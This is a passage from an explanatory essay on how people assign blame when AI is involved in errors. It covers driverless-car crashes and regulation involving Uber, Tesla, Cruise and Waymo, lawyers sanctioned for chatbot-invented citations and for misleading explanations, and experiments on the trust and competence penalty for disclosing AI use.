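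In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave crash stories from earlier Chinese and American studies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older language models from OpenAI. In the Chinese study, by Liu and Du, 325 people read that either the human driver or the automated system of a semi-automated car had caused a death. On a ten-point scale, they rated blame at 7.92 for the machine and its manufacturer and 7.42 for the human driver. GPT-4's ratings were also higher for the machine and its manufacturer (9.01 versus 8.30), while GPT-3.5's showed no significant difference.

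The American stories came from Hidalgo and colleagues and involved bad luck, such as a tree falling in the road. Their participants judged the driverless car's action more harmful, less morally right and more intentional than the human driver's. GPT-4 also rated the car's action as more harmful and less morally right, but tended to rate it as less intentional.

Chu and colleagues also wrote a new story, so that the models could not be repeating answers from their training data. In it, a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves on a cold, windy day to avoid another vehicle that has suddenly changed lane, and kills a pedestrian. They asked 259 Chinese adults as well as the models. The people rated the machine's blame at 6.73 and a human driver's at 5.24. GPT-4's ratings were 6.72 and 3.80, a gap nearly twice as large. Anyone who asks a chatbot who was at fault in a crash might get a more lopsided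 answer than a person would give, although a model's answers are not evidence of what people think.

The Chinese questions asked participants to rate the human driver as an individual but the automated system together with its manufacturer. Some of the extra blame may therefore be for a company that participants thought should have tested its car better.

### Why shared control reverses the result

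Participants judged the human more harshly in Awad and Levine's study and the machine more harshly in Franklin's and Chu's. Liu and Du's participants also blamed the machine more, even though the car in their crash had a human driver. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the difference, that a person in the car draws blame away from the machine.

The important difference between the studies seems to be how many drivers made a mistake. In Liu and Du's story, either the person or the machine caused the crash, so a reader who blamed the machine had no careless human to consider. When Awad and Levine described a mistake by only one driver, people and machines also received similar blame, and the human was blamed more only when both made mistakes.

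The path model explains part of this, because a person who monitors a machine has a duty to prevent its errors. But the person also got more blame when the machine was the monitor and failed to step in, so this duty can't be the whole explanation. As in the bank experiments, people choosing between a human and a machine seem to have preferred to blame the one who could answer for the failure.

It remains unclear why a machine driving alone gets more blame than a person driving alone. People may be partly blaming the manufacturer, and holding machines to a higher standard may explain the rest of the difference.

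A consultant who uses a chatbot is like a driver who fails to step in, and the experiments suggest that the consultant will get most of the blame. A council whose report-writing software publishes automatically is more like the company behind a driverless car.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

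The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the system was driving, to prevent erratic stops. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and reacted too late. The board named this inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

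In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state.

This matches the experiments in which both drivers erred. Awad and Levine note that the press focused on the distracted safety driver, as it had after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when an unsubstantiated rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

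The Tempe crash is also a better example of a moral crumple zone than either of the air accidents. The company disabled the automatic braking and left Vasquez alone to watch the road for hours, but only Vasquez was criminally convicted. Even so, Vasquez had more control than the copilots of flight 447. Watching the road was the whole job and needed no rare skill, and a driver who was looking ahead might have stopped in time.

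### A third of the fault and $243 million

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims' side.

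Tesla faced a far larger bill than McGee, though it had half as much of the fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that an award this large has no legal basis when the driver was mainly responsible. But a jury can think that McGee's carelessness contributed more to the crash and still want to punish Tesla for a design decision that affected every car it sold.

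The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that these features were not standard in 2019, that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane would also make cars stop for dangers that aren't there. The accelerator argument is the strongest, since it makes McGee look less like someone monitoring a machine and more like the driver. It is weaker against the complaint about the missing camera, which was meant to keep his eyes on the road.

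Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The $200 million in punitive damages is nearly five times Tesla's share but only about one and a half times the victims' total losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

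Awad and Levine warned that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver had also erred, and recommended setting safety standards by federal regulation instead. They were right about the division of fault in *Benavides*, but the punitive damages more than offset that leniency. One verdict is weak evidence of a trend, and Tesla had won two earlier trials over Autopilot in California in 2023.

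### The part of the crash Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her as well. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over with her trapped underneath.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It found the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video but that connection problems had interfered, and that the staff had not told officials about the dragging.

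The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the crash and how much for Cruise's silence. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. Neither penalty was for hitting the pedestrian. Like the lawyers who tried to hide where their citations came from, Cruise was penalized for what it said after the error.

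Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to correct the robotaxi's mistake. According to a California State Assembly document on driverless cars, the company lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A human driver who had dragged someone in the same way might have gone to prison, but other drivers would not have had to stop working.

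### A ticket for a driver, a permit for a fleet

When a person makes an illegal turn, a police officer can write a ticket, and the offence goes on that person's licence. Until recently, police in California had no equivalent for driverless cars. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story, describes how police in San Bruno saw a driverless taxi make an illegal U-turn in front of them but had no licensed driver to ticket. The taxi belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

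Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving put others at risk. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

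For a single offence, the notice is milder than a ticket. Section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, which created the notice, sets no fine, lets the manufacturer contest the violation and prevents anyone from treating the notice as proof that the car is unsafe. An earlier draft of the law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have had police cite the manufacturer. Critics quoted by the truckers' magazine Land Line objected that the law did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice.

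The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits the agency can place on a company, including how many cars it runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. If a company can't correct a problem, or its cars keep breaking the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. A company whose cars keep running red lights could therefore lose the right to operate any of them, while a person who runs a red light gets a fine and keeps driving.

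On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. The next day, another of its cars tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any California freeway, calling it an "imminent hazard" to public safety, as the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports.

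Waymo had paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in May, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It then resumed the service. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo responded to the ban by stopping driverless freeway rides in every area where it had offered them, though its cars kept running on city streets. These areas were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*).

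### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its driverless cars are in 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported in November. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that these figures did not prevent the ban. A video of one Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol circulated widely online.

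An 82% reduction means Waymo's cars have between five and six times fewer injury crashes, which may still not satisfy people. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that the public wants automated cars to be multiple orders of magnitude safer than human drivers. Two orders of magnitude would be a 99% reduction.

There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison:

- Waymo produced it. The company knows its own cars' crashes in detail, but has to estimate the rate for human drivers from police reports, which miss many minor crashes. Any correction for the missing crashes changes the result.
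- The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober adult in a new car would be a tougher rival.
- Most of the miles come from a few cities with mild weather, and Waymo only expanded onto freeways in 2025. A good record on city streets says little about closed lanes at freeway speed.
- Deaths are too rare to compare. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause about three in 270 million miles, and a difference of one or two could be luck.

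None of these objections is likely to explain a gap as large as 82%. The more important problem is that the figure counts only crashes. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone does not raise the injury rate, however close it comes to the workers, so Waymo's figure and the DMV's finding can both be right.

### Bias or a reasonable precaution

The DMV pointed out that Waymo's cars kept entering closed work zones, but it did not argue that human drivers enter them less often. Whether these repeated entries justify stopping a whole fleet depends on what the cars have in common.

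Suppose 1,000 human drivers and 1,000 identical robotaxis each pass a closed work zone once a week, and one pass in 500 ends with the car entering the zone. Each group averages two incursions a week, so both put the workers in roughly equal danger. If police ticket the two human drivers, the other 998 are about as likely as before to make the mistake next week. If the company corrects its software, all the robotaxis may stop making it. A single sanction is therefore much more effective when all the vehicles in a group share the cause of an error, even though the average error rate is the same.

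Shared errors also tend to occur in clusters. If a certain arrangement of cones confuses the software, every car that meets it may turn the same way, as the three cars did on 5 November. One incident is better evidence about the rest of the fleet than one person's mistake is about other people. Participants in Manoli's experiments judged AIs in general by the wrongdoing of one. That inference is sound between cars running the same software, but poor from Waymo's cars to another company's.

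One way to test for bias is to imagine human drivers sharing the same error. If a taxi firm had taught all its drivers to ignore a certain kind of barrier, and they kept doing so after a warning, a regulator would have good reason to restrict the firm's licence as well as ticket the drivers. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX after two crashes, although most of the aircraft had flown without trouble. The DMV's order passes this test fairly well because it followed a failed attempt to correct the problem, applied only to the roads where the problem arose, and will end when Waymo demonstrates a fix.

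The argument has limits. A fleet drives far more miles than any person, so its total number of errors will always look bad. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 20,000 years to cover 270 million miles, and would surely enter at least one work zone. A regulator should therefore look at errors per mile or per work zone, not at the total. A ban also sends some passengers back to human drivers. If Waymo's advantage holds on freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, though nobody outside the company can yet say whether that advantage holds.

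The extra blame in the experiments is harder to defend. The supermarket vehicle that swerved had bad luck, and the story described one crash, not a fleet with the same flaw. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgment is prejudice, reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar technology, or useful pressure on companies to improve it. An experimenter could test whether people are responding to the risk of repetition by telling some participants that thousands of cars run the same software, and others that the car is the only one of its kind. If they are, the extra blame should shrink for the car that has no copies.

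## Admitting AI use after an error is found

Like Cruise, a lawyer who files a false citation can be sanctioned more heavily for a misleading account of the error than for the error. Lawyers must check a citation whatever its source. But when a judge asks where a nonexistent case came from, the lawyer's answer is a new statement to the court and must be true.

Fucile explains in *Fessing Up*, a column for Washington State's bar, that the duty of candour in Rule 3.3 of the professional conduct rules applies only to what a lawyer knows to be false. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot usually didn't know that the case was invented, so the original filing may not break this rule. But a lawyer who learns that the case was invented and then calls it a typing error does break it.

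The source of the error also matters in practice, because a chatbot that invented one case may well have invented others, while a typing error affects one citation. A judge who is told that AI was involved knows to check the rest of the brief and the lawyer's other briefs.

### *Lnu v. Blanche*

The sanctions order in the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) describes how two lawyers made their position worse. Mike Sethi's law firm in California represented three people seeking asylum. Unlicensed law graduates drafted the firm's legal arguments, and Sethi signed the opening brief although no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it. The brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them.

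The government's lawyers did not point out the false citations. William Rounds, who worked with Sethi, found the two nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then called them "typographical errors" and asked the court to substitute two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither supported the main point for which he had cited the case it replaced. He did not mention the false quotations.

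At the hearing, Rounds told the judges it looked like a copy-and-paste error. They asked whether AI might have caused it, and he denied this three times in little more than a minute. Under further questioning, he conceded it was "possible" that the person who drafted the brief had used AI. The judges then looked further and found more misused cases in the reply brief, and five citations to nonexistent cases in two of Sethi's other appeals.

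The judges ordered both men to explain why they should keep the right to practise in that court. Sethi and Rounds now accepted that AI was probably the source. They apologised and hired a licensed lawyer to read future drafts. But they maintained that they had honestly believed the errors were typing errors, because the firm banned AI. The judges didn't believe them. In June 2026 the judges fined each man $2,500 and suspended him from practising before the court for six months. The two men also had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must declare under penalty of perjury whether AI was used to prepare a filing.

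The judges said the sanctions were severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour. If Sethi's correction had disclosed that someone had used AI against the firm's policy, and had apologised for the failure to check, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted". A lawyer who finds a hallucination in a filing must immediately tell the court and the other side what kind of error it is and how it happened. Sethi again failed to do this in one of the other appeals, where he called two invented cases "errors" and supplied real ones. In the judges' view, replacing a fake case does not withdraw the earlier claim that it was real.

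Harm to the clients cannot explain the penalty, because they won their appeal. The evidence that the lawyers lied is stronger for their denials of AI use than for their claim that the errors were typing mistakes. Rounds ruled out AI use, then conceded less than two minutes later that it was possible, so he can't have known that nobody had used it. What Sethi believed when he filed the correction is less certain. A lawyer who trusts his staff and hasn't read the cases might assume that somebody had mistyped a name. The judges inferred that both men knew this explanation was false from how implausible it was and how badly the replacement cases fitted.

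### What a believable typing error looks like

The judges wrote that not every small slip in a citation is misconduct. They tested the lawyers' story by asking how closely each false citation resembled the real one, whether the real case supported the point in the brief, and whether anyone could explain how the real citation had turned into the false one.

An American citation gives the parties' names, the volume and first page of the law report, and the year. The brief placed "Lay v. Holder" at volume 729, page 962, in 2013, while *Lai v. Holder* is at volume 764, page 1098, in 2014. A typo could turn "Lai" into "Lay", but it would not also change the volume, page and year. "Eduardo" and "Udo" share a year but differ in volume and page, and the names are not similar. Typos would not explain Nwaubani's substitutes for his three nonexistent cases either.

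"Eduardo v. Garland" also appeared in one of Sethi's other briefs with the same volume and page. It is very unlikely that someone made the same typing error twice, though someone may have copied the citation from one brief to the other.

Misplaced quotations are harder to judge. The judges acknowledged that a quotation can end up beside the wrong case when a lawyer rearranges sentences. One quotation in the asylum brief came from a different real case, but Sethi and Rounds never claimed that rearranging had caused the error, so the judges did not decide how they would have treated that explanation.

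Failing the test rules out a typing error, but it doesn't show that a citation came from AI, because a person could also have made up the case. Lawyers who don't yet know the source can still be candid, since the judges wrote that candour includes admitting uncertainty. Rounds could have told the judges at the hearing that he did not know how the cases had got into the brief.

### Evasive answers

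In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit considered the conduct of a lawyer whose answers changed as the court's questions became more specific. Heather Hersh was appealing sanctions against another lawyer at her firm, and her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations, most of them about the law of sanctions, and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked how she had checked the brief, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases".

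When the judges asked which ones, Hersh named six legal databases. The judges searched the case summaries on three of them and found none of the quotations. A fourth, Google Scholar, has no summaries, and the other two were generative AI products. When the judges asked directly about AI, Hersh admitted using it but said she had done so only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her. They concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief, and thought it likely that she had also used AI to write her first explanation. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

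Hersh's record may also have counted against her. In June 2025 another federal judge found that she had acted recklessly in a different case. He did not fine her but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine.

Other lawyers blame a person. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a young Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing cases from ChatGPT that he had not read. He discovered before the hearing that they were wrong or fictitious, but did not tell the judge or withdraw the motion. When the judge raised doubts, he blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed a sworn statement admitting that he had used ChatGPT himself. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days if he completed two years of probation, according to the official summary reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated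 Cases*.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* found that the most common excuse in court records was blaming an assistant. Other lawyers blamed a three-day deadline or an internet outage on the night of filing. A New York lawyer cited vertigo and malware. A Texas lawyer, whose law clerk had drafted the filing with AI, blamed computer trouble and submitted a $480 repair invoice. Some of these excuses may be true, and most lawyers do rely on assistants, but an overworked lawyer with computer trouble can still look up a case before signing.

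### An apology that was partly false

An Ontario judge dropped contempt proceedings against a lawyer over false citations and later learned that she had lied to him. Mary Hyun-Sook Lee, known as Jisuh Lee, practised alone in Toronto and argued a family case, *Ko v. Li*, before Justice Frederick Myers in May 2025. According to *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence* (Thiele, 2026), three of the four cases linked in her written argument did not exist, and in the fourth the court had decided the opposite of what she claimed.

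Lee told Myers that she had not used ChatGPT and did not know whether anyone in her office had. After he began the contempt proceedings, she wrote that her staff had used it, and she later told him that a law student had prepared the document. Myers accepted the apology. In his decision, which Sookman (2025) reproduces at length, he credited her with forthright admissions and ended the proceedings on the condition that she take courses and not bill her client for the work. He added that it hardly mattered whether AI, a clerk or a student had drafted the document.

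When the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates lawyers, asked Lee who on her staff had used ChatGPT, she at first refused to answer. She then admitted that no student had been involved. She had prepared the document herself and had not employed a law student since the previous summer. She blamed embarrassment and shock. In December 2025 Myers referred her to the province's Attorney General for contempt. In *From hallucination to indictment*, Escott (2025) attributes the referral mainly to the lie.

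Law Times' *‘Out of character’* reports that in July 2026 a tribunal suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the regulator C$10,000. The tribunal was "concerned" by her reckless reliance on AI and "extremely troubled" by the lies. It also took into account her remorse, her 30-year career without discipline, and her free work for a client who had lost legal aid. Law Gazette notes that the tribunal considered a heavier penalty. The contempt case was still open that month.

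Lee's lies about the student may have made her look less foolish, but they could not have reduced her responsibility, since by Myers's reasoning it made no difference who drafted the document. They misled Myers for about four months, so an apology can earn leniency even when part of it is false, as long as the judge believes it. The judge, the lawyer and the false citations stayed the same, but Myers's response changed from courses to a contempt referral when he learned that the explanation was untrue. Few cases show the effect of a lie so clearly, but Lee's case provides less evidence about the value of telling the truth from the start.

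### Lawyers who did admit it

Suryia Rahman, the New York lawyer in *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, took full responsibility for citing three nonexistent cases that a clerk had found using Google. She told the court that her husband had recently died at 39 and that her grief was the main reason she had not checked the citations. The judge, James Wicks, admonished her and ordered her to give the client a copy of his decision, but did not fine her. ABA Journal's *Confronted with AI hallucinations in filings, one court shows 'justifiable kindness'* reports that he cited her remorse, her "tragic personal circumstances" and her lack of bad faith. He also noted that she had no earlier sanctions. It is impossible to tell how much of the leniency was due to her admission.

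Fucile attributes the lack of sanctions in *United States v. Cohen* to a prompt apology by Michael Cohen's lawyer. The apology helped mainly as evidence of the lawyer's honesty, because the judge could punish only bad faith. In *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), a Massachusetts judge appreciated a lawyer's ready admission but still fined the lawyer $2,000.

The lawyer who made the most serious error among these cases admitted it. Stephen Aarons filed a brief written with ChatGPT in an appeal of a client's murder conviction in New Mexico. The brief described testimony by four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers, and attributed false testimony to real people. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), Aarons acknowledged that he had used ChatGPT, had not checked the brief and had not told his client. The court held him in contempt,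 fined him $5,000 and referred him for discipline.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) describes a lawyer named Amarsingh who admitted using AI in a lawsuit against Frontier Airlines, nine days before the Fifth Circuit fined Hersh. The next table compares these cases with those of the lawyers who misled a court.

| Case | What the lawyer told the court | Sanction |
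|---|---|---|
| *Hall* (2025) | Took full responsibility for a clerk's research | Admonishment; copy of the order to the client |
| *Amarsingh* (2026) | Admitted using AI | $1,000 fine; disciplinary referral |
| *Smith v. Farwell* (2024) | Readily accepted responsibility | $2,000 fine |
| *Sandoval*, Aarons's case (2026) | Admitted using ChatGPT without checking | Contempt; $5,000 fine; disciplinary referral |
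| *Noland* (2025) | Accepted responsibility; had not known that AI invents sources | $10,000 fine |
| *Fletcher* (2026) | Blamed public databases | $2,500 fine |
| *Lnu* (2026) | Blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 fine each; six-month suspension from that court |
| *Crabill* (2023) | Blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Ko v. Li*, Lee's case (2025–26) | Denied using AI, then blamed staff | Six-month suspension; C$10,000; contempt case |

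The two groups' fines overlap, and the two largest went to lawyers who had admitted what they did. Only lawyers who misled a court were suspended. A suspension can cost a lawyer far more than a fine, especially one who practises alone. But disciplinary bodies imposed Crabill's and Lee's suspensions, and the referrals of Amarsingh and Aarons could still lead to suspension.

### Does admitting it cause the lighter penalty?

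Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, examined 100 recent American cases involving lawyers, taken from Charlotin's database. For a stricter analysis, he kept only cases with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough information about what the lawyer did after the discovery. Serious consequences were markedly less common for lawyers who promptly admitted the error, and substantially more common for those who gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or added new inaccuracies. The original error still mattered a great deal, since nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence.

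A correlation like this could appear even if admissions had no effect. Suppose 50 lawyers make small errors and 50 make large ones, and judges impose serious penalties on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, whether or not the lawyers admit their errors. If 40 of the lawyers with small errors admit them promptly but only 10 of those with large errors do, then 16 of the 50 who admit (32%) will receive a serious penalty, compared with 34 of the 50 who don't (68%). The whole gap would come from the size of the errors. Lawyers may well behave this way, because one wrong citation is easier to admit than a brief full of them.

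A lawyer's earlier conduct can distort the comparison in the same way. EDRM's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026) discusses a Florida disciplinary case in which the lawyer already had federal sanctions for misconduct and misrepresentation. The AI errors were only further evidence of a wider pattern. A lawyer with that history is likely to mislead the judge about a hallucination and also to receive a heavy penalty for other reasons.

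The records are biased. Researchers often learn about a lawyer's candour from the order that imposes the penalty, and a judge who has chosen a severe penalty has reason to describe the evasions at length. But a lawyer who corrects an error before anyone notices it may never appear in a sanctions order, so the database could understate the benefit of admitting errors early.

The evidence that lying raises the penalty is much stronger than the evidence that admitting AI use lowers it. A lie breaks Rule 3.3, which gives the court something more to punish, and Lee's case shows one judge reacting to a lie. The best evidence that admitting helps is what judges say they would have done if the lawyers had been candid. The Fifth Circuit thought lesser sanctions "likely" for Hersh, and the Ninth Circuit thought they "may" have been warranted for Sethi and Rounds. An Ars Technica review of 23 cases,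 quoted in beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, found that many judges similarly advised lawyers to admit the use of AI at once, be humble, report the error to the bar and take a course. These remarks are partly meant to encourage other lawyers to own up. Feldman's results also suggest that admitting helps. The benefit is probably real, but its size is unknown.

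### Excuse and explanation

Judges respond differently to "A chatbot made up the case and I didn't check it" and "the chatbot misled me", though both mention AI. On the path model, the first statement helps a judge decide whether the lawyer meant to deceive, and it admits that the lawyer could have prevented the error. The second suggests that someone or something else had the duty to prevent it, but the lawyer accepted that duty by signing.

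The cases of Rahman and Maren Bam, whom an Arizona judge sanctioned a week later, show the difference. Both had filed a subordinate's work. Rahman mentioned the clerk but took the blame for not checking. Bam stressed that the writer was experienced and that the firm had relied on her, and later told the press that the arguments rested on real law. The judge removed Bam from the case, struck her brief and made her write apologies to three judges whose names she had attached to fake cases. The comparison is rough, because most of the authorities in Bam's brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported, and Rahman was in mourning.

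Elrod wrote in February 2026 that ignorance of what AI can do was certainly no longer an excuse. Five months later, the Ontario tribunal still counted Lee's inexperience with ChatGPT in her favour, though she had made her error in 2025, before Elrod's statement.

Admitting AI use may also look worse than admitting a typing error. Garner argues in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* that a bad citation used to suggest carelessness but now suggests that the lawyer let a machine do the thinking. This may be why Sethi and Rounds preferred to blame typing errors. The Ninth Circuit judges wrote that there is "no upside" to denying AI use, which is true once a court starts comparing volume and page numbers.

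No experiment seems to compare the two kinds of reply to the same error. The consultant who sold the council a false reference is not bound by Rule 3.3, but the council would have good reason to prefer the explanation. The council learns only whom else to blame from "The chatbot made it up." If the consultant hands over the conversation and lists the other references that came from it, the council can check those before it closes anything else.

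## What people lose by disclosing AI use

The council may think less of a consultant for disclosing that they used a chatbot, even if they checked every reference and made no errors. This disclosure penalty is a loss of trust, perceived competence or reward, and it differs from blame because nothing has gone wrong. Under the path model, people have no reason to blame anyone for a sound report unless they think using AI is itself a kind of cheating.

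Researchers isolate the penalty by changing only whether the person in a vignette used AI, or by putting different labels on the same work.

### Trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In each one, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

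Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether they disclosed voluntarily or because a rule required it. It fell most when a third party exposed them, for example with an AI detector, so staying silent avoids the loss of trust only if nobody finds out.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann studied why disclosing AI use lowers trust. People's written answers and a later experiment pointed to three doubts: whether using AI is a normal way to do such work, whether the user is as committed to the job, and whether the result reflects the user's own judgment. In their statistical model, each doubt leads to the next. If that is right, the penalty should fade as AI use becomes normal, because the first doubt will disappear. But the experiment varied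 only the disclosure, so it can't prove that the doubts arise in that order. People who consider AI use normal might still suspect a user of not trying.

Disclosure does less harm when people judge a text than when they judge a person. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, although about two-thirds of the readers said they preferred it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research abstracts written by people, edited by AI or generated by AI. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers speculated about where a text had come from when it had no disclosure, and a disclosure ended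 the speculation. *LLM or Human?* also cites an experiment by Rae in which a label did not change trust in a text's quality, but readers thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working.

### Competence and effort

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. Observers did rate employees who used AI worse on all three traits than employees who had other help or none. A poster of the results, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), adds that in a hiring task with real money at stake, people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

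The Duke researchers also found that observers judged AI users more harshly than people who asked a colleague or used other software, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* The harsher judgment therefore cannot be explained simply by a dislike of people who need help. Shaffer and colleagues had found the same pattern with doctors.

University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised AI use far less for writing code or organising schedules than for social tasks. People who delegated a social task to AI came across as lazy and as caring less about the task and what it stood for.

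Patients may react to the lack of both effort and care, though the evidence about patients is thin. Mentioning AI in the family doctor's advertisement put people off, while the heart patients in focus groups were mostly untroubled. Neither study tested how patients react to learning that AI had taken part in care they had already received. The penalty could be larger after bad news, when a patient has reason to wonder how carefully the doctor looked.

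### Paying to punish AI users

Giving someone a low rating costs the rater nothing. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using AI. One group counted emojis in five picture grids for a bonus of 20p per correct answer. Some of them could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right.

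A second group of 491 people, representative of the UK population, then received 40p each. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy the bonuses of people who had got all five answers right. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and nobody gained from it. Participants learned how many answers each person had looked up, either from the experimenters' record or from the person's own report. On average they destroyed these shares of the £1 bonus:

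| Answers taken from the AI | Share destroyed, use on record | Share destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed 9.8% of the money of people who had no access to AI, which serves as the baseline because some people destroy money for no clear reason. People who had looked up every answer with AI lost 26 percentage points more. Destroying 36p cost the average participant only about 7p of their own money.

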